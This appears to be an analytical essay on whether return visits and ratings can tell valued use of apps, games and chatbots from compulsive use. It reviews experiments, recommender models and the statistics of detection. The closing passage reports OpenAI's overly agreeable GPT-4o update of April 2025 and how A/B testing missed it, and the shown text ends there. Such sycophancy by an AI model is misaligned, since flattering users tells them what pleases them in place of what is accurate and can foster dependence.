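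The people with problems spent 21.6 percent more time on Facebook and started 13.5 percent more sessions than other users of the same age and gender who had similar numbers of friends and had been on the site for about as long. They also rated their time there as 9.1 percent more valuable.

People might justify a bad habit by telling themselves it is worthwhile. Cheng and colleagues doubt this explanation because the same people did not rate their Facebook interactions as more meaningful than other users did. Their doubt is reasonable, but the evidence is not decisive, since someone can rationalize in one answer and not in another.

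People can also find Facebook valuable without enjoying it much. For example, people who had recently gone through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use, and some of them might have depended on the site for company. The survey therefore doesn't show that people who reported problematic use had more fun on Facebook, but it also doesn't support the idea that they got less out of it.

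These users also sent 62.7 percent more messages than the comparison group and spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed, so their extra time did not go mainly to scrolling. In Guo and colleagues' phone study, messaging was among the activities people regretted least. An activity can apparently cause little regret each time and still be part of a pattern that people find hard to control.

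The differences between the groups were small. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread between people, was 0.28 for time, 0.24 for the number of different hours of the day in which people visited, and 0.16 for the number of sessions. So in the logs, total time separated the groups slightly better than return frequency did, the opposite of what Wadsley and Ihssen's survey would suggest. Perhaps people who feel strong urges notice and remember their checking more, which would strengthen the link in a survey but not in a log.

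A difference of 0.28 does little to help identify individual users who have a problem. Suppose Facebook has 10,000 users, of whom 310 have a problem, and flags anyone who spends more time on the site than 90 percent of the users without problems. It would flag 969 people without a problem. If time spent followed a bell curve in both groups, it would also flag about 16 percent of those with a problem, or 49 people. Fewer than one in 20 of the people flagged would have a problem, which is only slightly better than choosing users at random.

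### Playtime, enjoyment and wellbeing

Games companies have shared playtime records with outside researchers. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, matched surveys to two weeks of records for 471 players of a *Plants vs. Zombies* game and 2,756 players of *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*. Those who played more felt slightly better. An extra ten hours of play over the two weeks was associated with wellbeing 0.10 standard deviations higher in the first game and 0.06 higher in the second.

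The researchers also asked players whether the game was fun. Their enjoyment made no clear difference to the link between playtime and wellbeing. This doesn't show whether the heaviest players enjoyed the game less. Finding that out would require comparing playtime with enjoyment directly.

People who feel good may play more, so a better test follows the same players over time. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) did this with 38,935 players of seven games, surveying them three times, about two weeks apart. Their statistical model separated changes in one person from lasting differences between people.

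When someone played an hour a day more than usual, their mood over the next two weeks was 0.03 points higher on a 13-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.16. Vuorre and colleagues calculate that a typical player would need to add about ten hours a day to notice the difference. Why people played seemed to matter more. A one-point rise in intrinsic motivation, or playing because the game is interesting or fun, predicted a 0.18-point rise in life satisfaction on an 11-point scale. A one-point rise in feeling pressured to play predicted a 0.11-point fall, though its interval included zero.

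On average, both playtime and intrinsic motivation fell during the study, which looks more like people losing interest in a game than like wanting without liking. But the averages are hard to interpret because 60 to 79 percent of players, depending on the game, didn't return for the second survey. Those who dropped out had felt more pressure to play and were less satisfied with their lives, so their data would have mattered most for studying compulsion.

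Unusually, Vuorre and colleagues had both session records and repeated answers about motivation from the same players, but they used them to study wellbeing. They have published their data, so someone could count how many players started more sessions while enjoying the game less. Three surveys would give only a rough estimate of how each player's enjoyment changed. *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* describes a richer source, with detailed records of what 11,080 players did in *PowerWash Simulator* over 222 days and their survey answers about wellbeing and motivation.

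More recent work covers many games, though mostly among light players. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) used Nintendo's records of more than 140,000 hours of play by 703 American adults. Hours played in the previous two weeks didn't predict wellbeing, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to matter. People who thought that gaming supported their work, relationships and daily routines had higher wellbeing than people who thought it interfered. This link could run in either direction, because people who are generally content may judge their hobbies more kindly.

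More than half of these players had no recorded session in the two weeks before the survey, and the busiest tenth averaged only an hour a day. The records also didn't cover games from other publishers. The study is decent evidence that ordinary gaming is harmless, but it included too few heavy players to be good evidence about compulsion.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Surveys and logs can't easily show whether people use an app more than they would choose to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this with an experiment. In spring 2020 they recruited American adults who agreed to install an Android app that recorded what was on their screen every five seconds. The 1,933 people in the final analysis averaged 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

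The researchers randomly chose a quarter of the participants and, for three weeks, paid them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of those apps, up to $150. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Apparently, much of the time they had spent on the apps was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them.

After the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Economists call this habit formation, which means that using something now makes a person use it more later. The cause may not be a habit in the everyday sense, since people who post less for three weeks may also get fewer replies and so have less reason to return.

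Separately, the researchers let 60 percent of the participants set daily time limits on their apps. Changes took effect the next day, so people couldn't raise a limit on impulse, though most could postpone one after a delay. Participants didn't have to set limits and weren't paid for doing so, but 78 percent still had limits in the last three weeks that were tight enough to have restricted their original use. Access to the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which someone happy with their phone use would have little reason to do.

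Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems, meaning use beyond what people would have chosen for themselves in advance. They started with the effect of the limits in the first three weeks, 24.3 minutes a day, and assumed that the limits had removed all temptation. They then added the effect of habit. In their model, a person carries a stock of past use, and

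use = base + λ × stock

where base is what the person would use without any habit, and λ (lambda) is how much extra use each unit of stock causes. A share ρ (rho) of the stock and of the latest use carries over from one three-week period to the next. When someone's use is steady, the stock settles at ρ / (1 − ρ) times their use, and so

use = base / (1 − λρ / (1 − ρ))

The after-effects of the bonus supply both unknowns. With the reductions of 56, 19 and 12 minutes,

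ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.29

λ = 19 / (0.29 × 56) ≈ 1.2

Using unrounded data, the researchers got 0.299 and 1.15, so the denominator is about 0.51. Removing 24.3 minutes of temptation from the base therefore reduces long-run use by 24.3 / 0.51, or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31 percent of the original 153 minutes.

The experiment directly supports only about half of this 31 percent figure. The other half depends on the model, which predicts that the limits should have had a growing effect as old habits faded. The effect instead shrank slightly, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. The figure could also be too low, because people could postpone their limits, which therefore probably didn't remove all temptation, and because most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave more than 48 minutes. Self-control problems probably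 accounted for at least 16 percent of these volunteers' use, and 31 percent is plausible.

Temptation in this model resembles wanting, but the researchers compared it with people's plans and never asked how much anyone enjoyed a session. Cutting back improved the bonus group's overall wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Their happiness didn't change reliably, so they apparently lost little pleasure by using these apps nearly an hour less a day, even though they had kept choosing to use them.

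Participants also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. It cautions that the data come from 2020, before short videos became so popular, and that people can overuse a product and still get a lot from it. It puts the yearly cost of overuse to Americans at about $20 billion, while estimates of what they gain from a single social media platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

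### How many people are addicted?

Estimates of how many people have a problem depend heavily on the definition.

| Who counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Facebook users who report serious harm and either very little control or strong worry about missing posts (Cheng and colleagues) | 3.1% |
| Young adults with at least five of nine symptoms of problematic social media use (Wadsley and Ihssen) | 6.2% |
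| Young adults who believe they are addicted to social media (Wadsley and Ihssen) | 29.9% |
| Phone users who often or always have at least one sign of a more severe addiction (Allcott and colleagues) | 41% |
| Young adults who believe they use social media too much (Wadsley and Ihssen) | 60.8% |

In Wadsley and Ihssen's survey, nearly five times as many people believed they were addicted as met the scale's cut-off. The researchers conclude that people over-diagnose themselves. Anderson's more recent comparison for Instagram supports this conclusion.

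Some of these people may be right about themselves, though. The cut-off of five symptoms matches one proposed for gaming disorder, but someone with four, including failed attempts to cut down and lying about their use, could reasonably call themselves addicted. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the average participant had only two symptoms.

People can overestimate their addiction while underestimating their use. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, participants without a bonus or limits repeatedly underestimated their future use of the apps by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. So a person who says "I'm addicted" may be mistaken about the disorder but right that they will spend longer on the app than they intend.

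### Checking, total time or change in one person

Checking has the most support as a sign of wanting among the patterns a log can show. In Wadsley and Ihssen's survey, it was associated with people's stated urges, their reactions to logos and how quickly they approached the logos. But most of that evidence comes from people's own estimates of how often they check, and in Facebook's server records the number of sessions barely differed between people with problems and everyone else. Frequent checking probably shows that an app attracts someone, but it is much weaker evidence that they can't resist it.

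Total time is a worse sign of wanting because people also spend longer on things they like. In Facebook's records, it is slightly more closely related to reported problems, but the game studies found that it has almost no relationship with ordinary players' well-being. Two people who each spend three hours a day on their phones could also differ greatly in how much of that time they would have chosen in advance.

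Tracking changes in one person's use and enjoyment avoids many of these difficulties, because lasting differences in age, personality or number of friends don't affect the comparison. But this approach also has the least direct evidence, since none of these studies looked for people whose returns and enjoyment ratings moved in opposite directions. File and colleagues' results suggest that such people exist, since heavier users reported more wanting but no more liking. However, a comparison between people can't show how any of them developed this pattern.

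The bonus experiment also suggests a harmless way for use and enjoyment to diverge. If using an app this month makes someone use it more next month, their visits can keep rising for a while after a small initial push, such as a new phone or a dull week at work, even if they enjoy each visit as much as before. The divergence in their log would come only from an ordinary habit that was still growing.

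## Models that infer a service's value from return visits

Most companies have far more usage logs than ratings or regret reports, so several groups of researchers have tried to estimate a service's value to people from their behaviour. OpenAI does this informally when it treats regular return visits as a sign of usefulness. A mathematical model makes the assumptions behind such an estimate explicit, and shows what the estimate would be for someone who wants a service more than they like it.

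### Why session length is ambiguous

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person scrolling through a feed of posts or videos. An impulsive system and a reflective system share control of each decision to continue. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective system decides, taking into account how much time the person is likely to lose to impulse later in the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's real ones.

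Four numbers describe the feed and the person:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | Moreishness | The chance that an item triggers the impulsive system |
| q | Span | The chance, after each item, that the person is still interested in more |
| v̄ | Value | The average benefit of an item while the person is interested |
| W | Outside option | What the person could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes |

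A visit has two phases. In the first, the person is interested and views 1/(1 − q) items on average, gaining v̄ − W from each. In the second, they have had enough, but impulse keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs them W. Adding the phases together gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A visit can therefore be long because the person stayed interested or because they found it hard to stop. The table compares two invented feeds, both with v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

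| | q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Total length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science videos | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The average visit to either feed lasts ten items, but people get four times as much out of the science videos. A company that recorded only session length couldn't tell the feeds apart.

Suppose the company now makes the gossip more moreish and changes nothing else. Visits get longer and people get less from them. When p reaches 10/11, the average visit lasts 15 items and the net benefit is zero. If p rises further, the reflective system stops the person from visiting at all, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero, with the longest visits coming just before the person quit.

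Session length can be a misleading measure of value even when people aren't acting on impulse. People may spend longer on a series of instructional videos than on one short video that would have taught them the same thing. In the model, the series has a higher span but a lower value.

In this model, return visits are better evidence of a service's value than visit length is, because the reflective system decides whether to open the app. A person who expects a visit to do them more harm than good stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that a company should worry if visits are getting longer while fewer people make them. They note an exception for platform content embedded in another site, since people who come across it there start using it without having decided to. A notification could have a similar effect.

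They also distinguish moreishness from addiction. In economic models of addiction, past use changes how much a person benefits from using, or not using, later. In their model, yesterday's visit has no effect on today's.

### Fast and slow returns

Researchers at Meta extended the idea to return visits in *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024). They object that users in Kleinberg's model either visit or stay away, whereas real people visit more or less often depending on how satisfied they are. They assume that valuable visits keep bringing a person back for a long time, while an impulse brings them back only for a short time.

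Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which a person visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′))]

Here λ(t) is the expected number of visits per day at time t, and μ is the background rate, or how often the person would visit if earlier visits had no influence. The sum Σ runs over all earlier visits, and t′ is the time of each one, so t − t′ is the number of days since that visit.

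Inside the brackets, the first term covers returns driven by impulse and the second those driven by value. α₁ is the average number of further visits that one visit directly triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the average number it directly triggers through value. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two effects fade. The exponential e^(−β(t−t′)) starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero, and the factor β in front of it makes each visit's effect total α over all future time.

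In the full model, α₁ and α₂ vary from visit to visit, depending on how closely the visit's content matches two hidden profiles, one of what the person finds moreish and one of what they find valuable. Agarwal and colleagues cap each α at 0.5 so that a visit triggers at most one other visit on average. Otherwise visits could multiply without limit.

The key assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so that returns driven by impulse fade faster. Suppose that α₁ = α₂ = 0.4, β₁ = 2 per day and β₂ = 0.05 per day. After t days, the share of an effect that has already played out is 1 − e^(−βt). At five days this is

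impulse: 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%

value: 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

The next table gives the average number of returns that one visit has directly triggered by each point.

| Days since the visit | Impulse-driven returns | Value-driven returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Impulse and value eventually produce the same number of returns, but on the first day impulse produces about 18 times as many. With these numbers, a company that judged its content by next-day returns would mostly be measuring impulse. Returns several weeks later would be much better evidence of value.

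Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data would determine all the hidden numbers, because only one pair of exponential curves with different speeds can add up to a given total. Their proof also requires that the content be varied and that what a person sees not depend on when they visited before. A chatbot would often break that last condition, because someone who comes back after an hour may well continue the same conversation, so the timing of their return affects what they see.

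The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own model. The estimates of what the person found moreish and what they found valuable improved as the data grew, but were very inaccurate when the two effects faded at the same speed. In another test, choosing items by their estimated value gave the simulated user the highest value possible. Choosing them by value and moreishness combined gave only about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly. Because the simulated user behaved exactly as the model assumes, these results show that the method works if the assumptions are true, but they aren't evidence that people behave this way.

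The method may also need more data than any one person can supply. The test of fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Rougher estimates would need less data, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people who behave alike. But a pooled estimate could hide a person whose wanting and liking had diverged.

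### Lasting wanting would count as value

The calculation can find only a fast effect and a slow effect. Calling the slow effect "value" depends on the assumption that impulses fade quickly. According to incentive-sensitization theory, though, sensitized wanting can last for months or years. If a chatbot sensitized someone, the model would count much of the resulting use as value.

Some of that person's returns would still look impulsive. An urge that starts when they get into bed might bring them back three times in an hour and then pass. But they would still respond more strongly to getting into bed, so they would also visit more often the next night and the next month. The model could attribute those later visits only to the slow effect or the background rate.

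Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which a person's visits may have little to do with their experience of the platform. They also accept that someone may keep returning to a service that does not serve their long-term goals. They still expect their method to be a better guide than engagement across a whole population, and they cite evidence that value and long-term retention go together. This is a reasonable case for using the method to improve a service for its average user, but the method does not protect users who are unusual.

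Ordinary habits would cause the same error, and they are much more common. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment with phone users, about 30 percent of the stock of past use carried over from one three-week period to the next. This means habit faded at about 0.057 per day, since e^(−0.057 × 21) is about 0.3. The slow effect in the invented example above fades at a similar rate, 0.05 per day, so habit can easily last long enough to be mistaken for value.

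Harmful use can also persist in more recent simulations. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated users who acted partly from habit and partly from planning, and exposed them to a recommender that maximized engagement. Users for whom most content was addictive mostly settled into choosing short-term rewards over their own wellbeing. Adding a second module that discouraged long sessions substantially reduced this behaviour. These users were synthetic too, but the results show that persistent use doesn't imply value in a model that includes habit.

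The opposite error is also possible. Someone preparing for a job interview might consult a chatbot nine times in two days, get the job, and not need the chatbot again for a year. Agarwal's method would attribute those visits to impulse, although they may have been among the most valuable the person ever made.

These mistakes would matter most if a company used the estimates to choose what people see. A recommender that maximized the slow effect would favour the content most likely to bring people back weeks later, including any that built a lasting compulsion. Agarwal and colleagues similarly warn that a company can raise its count of daily active users with moreish content, as long as each visit triggers the next one before the impulse fades. This weakens OpenAI's case for daily returns more than its case for monthly ones.

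### What ratings would add

Return visits alone can't show whether people keep benefiting from a service or just keep wanting to use it, so a natural next step is to add ratings. The simplest approach is to check whether people are happier after longer visits. Kleinberg and colleagues work out what a company should find if a survey after each visit gives an unbiased but noisy measure of that visit's net benefit.

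Satisfaction can rise with visit length even when a feed is very moreish, because a longer visit probably contains more wanted items as well as more unwanted ones. In the gossip feed above, the average net benefit rises from about 5.5 for visits of 10 items to about 7.7 for visits of 25, then falls to about −2 for visits of 60. Fewer than one visit in 25 lasts more than 25 items, so longer visits would look better in nearly all of the company's data, although half of the items in an average visit are unwanted. The company would have to look specifically at its longest visits to find the problem.

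A more direct method is to ask people how long they had meant to stay. If they wanted five items and viewed ten, setting p/(1 − p) equal to the five extra items gives p = 5/6. This fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that people's regret was more closely related to overrunning than to session length. But minimizing unwanted time is a poor goal for a company, because unwanted time is also zero when people never visit. Some moreish content is also good enough to make up for the unwanted time people spend on it.

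Anwar and colleagues combine choices and ratings in a single calculation. An item's choice score and rating score give two equations for its enrichment and temptation. For the short clips in the earlier example, these are:

0.3 × enrichment + 0.7 × temptation = 6.8

0.8 × enrichment + 0.2 × temptation = 4.8

The only solution is an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8, but an analyst has to know the weights to find it. An analyst who wrongly assumed that temptation had no effect on ratings would estimate enrichment at 4.8, so the clips would seem better for the person than they are.

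Under these equations, ratings can stay flat while people get less out of each clip. Suppose the clips' temptation rises by 4 and their enrichment falls by 1. The rating score doesn't change, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, but the choice score rises by 2.5, so the person watches more. If these weights are right, flat ratings alongside rising use are a sign that enrichment has fallen.

But the weights might also change, since a tired or stressed person may give less weight to enrichment when choosing. If that weight dropped from 0.3 to 0.1, the choice score for the original clips would rise from 6.8 to 7.6 with no change in the clips or their rating. Choices and ratings therefore can't show whether the clips' pull got stronger or the person gave enrichment less weight.

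No one has yet tested this method on real choices and ratings together. Anwar and colleagues used a large set of film ratings from the website MovieLens, but it did not include which films people were shown as recommendations or clicked on, so they reconstructed plausible clicks from the times of the ratings. They also assumed that temptation had not affected the ratings, the same assumption that inflated the estimate above. Their recommender gave simulated viewers more enrichment than one based on ratings or one based on clicks, but the simulation used the researchers' own model of how viewers choose.

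Their work does show why a company can't simply recommend whatever people rate highest. One of the researchers ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. People may likewise return to a service rarely because they have more tempting alternatives, not because they dislike it.

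Ratings can also measure how much people gain, which choices often can't. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models people who have no impulsive side and always pick the option they value most. Most of them prefer popular items, but a few would love niche ones. If people who would love niche items are rare enough, a platform gets the most use by never showing any. In one calculation, a policy that tried out both kinds of item raised people's total benefit by 53 percent and reduced use by only about 0.1 percent. Usage can therefore stay almost the same while value differs greatly, even when nobody is acting on impulse.

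A company could look for lasting wanting by combining ratings with Agarwal's slow effect (α₂). Suppose its typical users rate their visits at 80 and have an α₂ of 0.32, or 0.004 per rating point. At that rate, a user who rates his visits at 50 should have an α₂ of about 0.20. If his is 0.40, enjoyment explains only half of the slow effect, and the other half might be wanting.

That conclusion depends on other assumptions. His ratings would have to measure only how much he likes the visits, and each point of liking would have to affect how often he returns as much as it does for other people. He would also have to have no habits, deadlines or dull but useful tasks that could explain the extra visits. If Dana started asking her chatbot routine questions at work, she would show the same excess of visits, even compared with her own past. A company would need to know why people came, as well as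 how often and how much they enjoyed it.

### When breaks bring people back

In another model, ratings and returns are linked from the start. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, assume that good recommendations make people return sooner, while heavy use wears out their interest. They borrow their equations from ecology, where predators multiply by eating prey until the prey runs short. Here visits play the part of the predators and interest the part of the prey:

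new visit rate = old visit rate × (1 − d + b × interest)

The number d is the natural decline in visits, and b is how strongly the recommendations draw the person back, which rises with the person's ratings. Interest lies between 0 and 1 and recovers over time, but more slowly when the person visits often.

If d = 0.2 and b = 0.5, visits keep increasing as long as interest is above 0.4, so someone whose interest falls from 0.9 to 0.5 will still visit more and more often. If their ratings fell along with their interest, their use and enjoyment would diverge until interest dropped below 0.4, when their visits would start to decline too. In this model, divergence is a normal stage of getting tired of something. Divergence caused by compulsion should last longer, so a company would learn more from a divergence that persisted for months than from one that had just appeared.

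A well-timed break lets interest recover, and can increase visits in the long run. The best share of visits at which to suggest a break is

1 − 2d/b

or zero if that is negative. With the numbers above, the platform should suggest a break at one visit in five, which would raise the long-run visit rate by about 4 percent. Saig and Rosenfeld tested their approach on simulated users whose behaviour depended partly on real film ratings. It increased visits by about 6 percent compared with never suggesting breaks.

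This rule could be unhelpful or even harmful for someone who has lost control of their use. Because b rises with ratings, the platform suggests the most breaks to people who rate the content highly, and fewer as a person's enjoyment falls. The rule is also meant to increase long-term engagement, so a break that led a compulsive user to visit more would count as a success. Saig and Rosenfeld argue that increasing long-term engagement requires looking after people's wellbeing, but they don't measure wellbeing.

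In Kleinberg's model, a break gives the reflective system a chance to take over. This makes little difference to people who are still interested, but it lets people leave if they have had enough. If many people close the app as soon as a break appears, the content is probably moreish. A suggested break is therefore a useful experiment as well as a possible remedy. However, it only measures behavior within a visit, and someone who leaves at the break may be back in ten minutes.

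### When using is a mistake

All of these models treat at least some of what people do as evidence of what they value. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts' use is often a mistake, that experience makes a person more sensitive to the cues that trigger such mistakes, and that addicts understand this weakness and try to manage it.

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. That inference fails when a cue triggers a mistaken choice, however often the person repeats that choice. This is a bigger problem for Agarwal's method than a wrong estimate of how fast impulses fade, because mistaken visits could continue as long as the person keeps encountering the cue.

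In this account, experience increases sensitivity to cues, much as in incentive-sensitization theory. This explains how someone's visits could rise while the service and their opinion of it stayed the same, since each visit would make the next cue harder to ignore.

Not all use is a mistake, even in someone with an addiction, so an analyst has to decide which choices to trust. One guide is how people try to manage their own behaviour. A time limit set on Sunday for the following week probably reflects a considered preference, whereas opening the app in bed on Tuesday may be a response to a cue. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest that if more people choose to add break reminders while a platform is optimizing for engagement, the extra engagement is probably making them worse off.

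Self-management can also hide a problem in return counts. Suppose a woman deletes a chatbot app every Monday and reinstalls it every Friday because she knows she can't use it moderately during the working week. If she used to open it every day, she now returns less often, and Agarwal's method would probably produce a lower estimate of how much she values it. The deletions are much better evidence of her difficulty than the number of visits.

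## How reliable the divergence is as a sign of compulsion

A company can count someone's visits almost exactly, but it learns about their enjoyment only through ratings, which vary from one visit to the next. People give lower scores when they are tired or when an answer happens to be poor, so a line fitted to a few scores can slope downwards even if the person enjoys the service as much as ever.

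### Noise in one person's ratings

The standard error of a slope is roughly how far the estimated slope typically lies from the true one. If ratings scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of σ, and the scatter on one visit is unrelated to the scatter on the next, then

standard error = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is now the number of the session.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's ratings of how engaging the warmer chatbots were fell by an average of 0.17 points per session. Suppose that one person's enjoyment really does fall at that rate, and that their ratings scatter by 15 points. The 15 is an assumption, not a measurement from the trial. Over 20 sessions the sum in the formula comes to 665, so

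standard error = 15 / √665 ≈ 0.58

The typical error is more than three times the size of the fall. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimated slope will point downwards only about 61 percent of the time, and a coin toss would manage 50. More sessions help a great deal:

| Rated sessions | Standard error | Chance that the estimated slope is negative | Chance that it shows a fall of more than two standard errors |
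|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 61% | 4% |
| 40 | 0.21 | 80% | 12% |
| 72 | 0.085 | 98% | 50% |
| 91 | 0.060 | 99.8% | 80% |

Analysts often trust a slope only if it is at least twice its standard error. This person's true slope meets that threshold after about 72 rated sessions, when their enjoyment has dropped by 12 points. Even then, the estimated slope has only an even chance of meeting it, because the estimate is as likely to be shallower than the true slope as steeper.

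Real ratings would probably require more than 72 sessions, because a bad week can lower several ratings in a row. If neighbouring ratings have a correlation of 0.3, the number rises to nearly 90. The calculation also assumes that enjoyment keeps falling at the same rate, but a decline caused by fading novelty would level off.

Steep falls are much easier to detect. Over only eight weeks of data, Dana's weekly averages fell by 2.7 points a week, more than seven times the standard error of about 0.37. Noise is mainly a problem for a company that wants to catch a small change early.

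Sorting people only by the direction of their slopes is even riskier. In a group whose returns and enjoyment aren't changing at all, half will seem to return more often by chance, and half will seem to enjoy it less. If those errors are unrelated, a quarter of the group will appear to diverge, slightly more than the 23 percent whom Kirk and colleagues described as showing signals of dependency.

Flat ratings also count towards divergence, but it is hard to establish that ratings are flat. Even if someone's estimated slope over 20 sessions is exactly zero, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 22 points over those sessions to a rise of about 22.

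A company with a million users can measure their average trend very precisely, but this doesn't help it pick out individuals. Even if no user had changed, about 23,000 would show a fall of more than two standard errors by chance, and a new group would do so each time the company looked at new data.

### Harmless reasons for a real divergence

Collecting more ratings reduces the noise, but a real divergence can still have nothing to do with compulsion. For example, a teacher might spend his first month with a chatbot asking for silly poems and rate those visits at 90. By spring, he might be using it three times a day to draft worksheets and rating those visits at 70, because the novelty has gone but the chatbot has become more useful to him.

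A deadline can produce the same pattern faster. Someone finishing a dissertation may open a chatbot more often every week for two months and enjoy it less every week because she is exhausted. Her visits should drop soon after she hands it in, so a company could avoid this false alarm by waiting to see whether they do, but people with a real problem would then go longer without help.

Some people return to a dull tool because they need it. An office manager whose employer moves all its expense claims to a chatbot will use it more often as the claims increase, and he has no reason to rate the experience highly.

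Illness is the hardest of these cases to interpret. A woman with a new diagnosis may ask about symptoms and side effects several times a night and give low ratings because the answers frighten her. Her log would show her returning more often, for short visits late at night, and giving lower ratings. She may be learning what she needs to know, or she may have become unable to stop seeking reassurance, and the timing of her visits can't show which.

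Gambling researchers have the same difficulty. Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*, point out that identical betting can carry very different risks. Long hours of gambling may be a harmless hobby for one person and a way of coping with distress for another, and the operator usually can't collect the information needed to tell which.

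What people use a chatbot for may be a better sign of problematic use than how often they use it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after asking them why they used AI. People with stronger motives of any kind, from escaping problems to getting things done, later reported more problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties explained more of this link than frequency of use did. Even among people with practical motives, emotional use accounted for almost all of the link.

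The study is small, and its questions overlap. The scale of problematic use includes turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is a kind of emotional use, so some of the link between emotional and problematic use comes from the questions themselves. The study still gives a company a reason to treat the teacher's worksheets differently from a nightly conversation about loneliness, even if the two users' visits and ratings change in the same way.

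### How many flagged users would be true cases

Because compulsive use is probably rare, even a fairly accurate detector would flag mostly people who are fine. Suppose that 2 percent of users are compulsive. Suppose also that a detector flags 80 percent of them, which is its sensitivity, and correctly leaves alone 90 percent of everyone else, which is its specificity. All three figures are invented, since nobody has measured them for chatbots. Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

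| | Compulsive | Not compulsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged users, or 14 percent, are true cases, and the rest are false alarms. The detector is still of some use, because a flagged user is seven times as likely as the average user to be compulsive.

Catching more compulsive users would barely change the share of flagged users who are true cases. Even at 100 percent sensitivity, that share would be 17 percent. Raising the specificity from 90 to 99 percent instead would bring it to 62 percent. A company therefore has more to gain from ruling out users whose pattern comes from deadlines or dull tools than from finding the last few compulsive users.

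The share of flagged users who are true cases also depends on who uses the service. Ghaharian and colleagues cite estimates that 1.4 percent of adults worldwide meet the criteria for problem gambling, but about 16 percent of people who play online casino games or slots do. If prevalence were 16 percent, 60 percent of the users flagged by the same detector would be true cases. Prevalence among users of a general-purpose chatbot is likely to be closer to the low figure, while among users of a romantic role-play app it might be closer to the high one.

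How reliable a flag needs to be depends on what the company does with it. Asking 1,140 people whether they are happy with how much they use the service takes each of them a few seconds. Locking them out would wrongly penalize 980 people who were just having a busy month. The company could also act only on people who fail a second check. If that check were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 57 percent of the people who failed both would be compulsive users, but the company would find only 128 of the 200. The mistakes would probably be related, since someone who uses the chatbot more because of a deadline may also say that they use it too much.

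### The GPT-4o test

Divergence also misses people who keep enjoying a service that is bad for them. OpenAI encountered a version of this problem in April 2025 with an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It later withdrew the update.

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing them with everyone else. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the comparison covers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. So the company had measures of both liking and returning.

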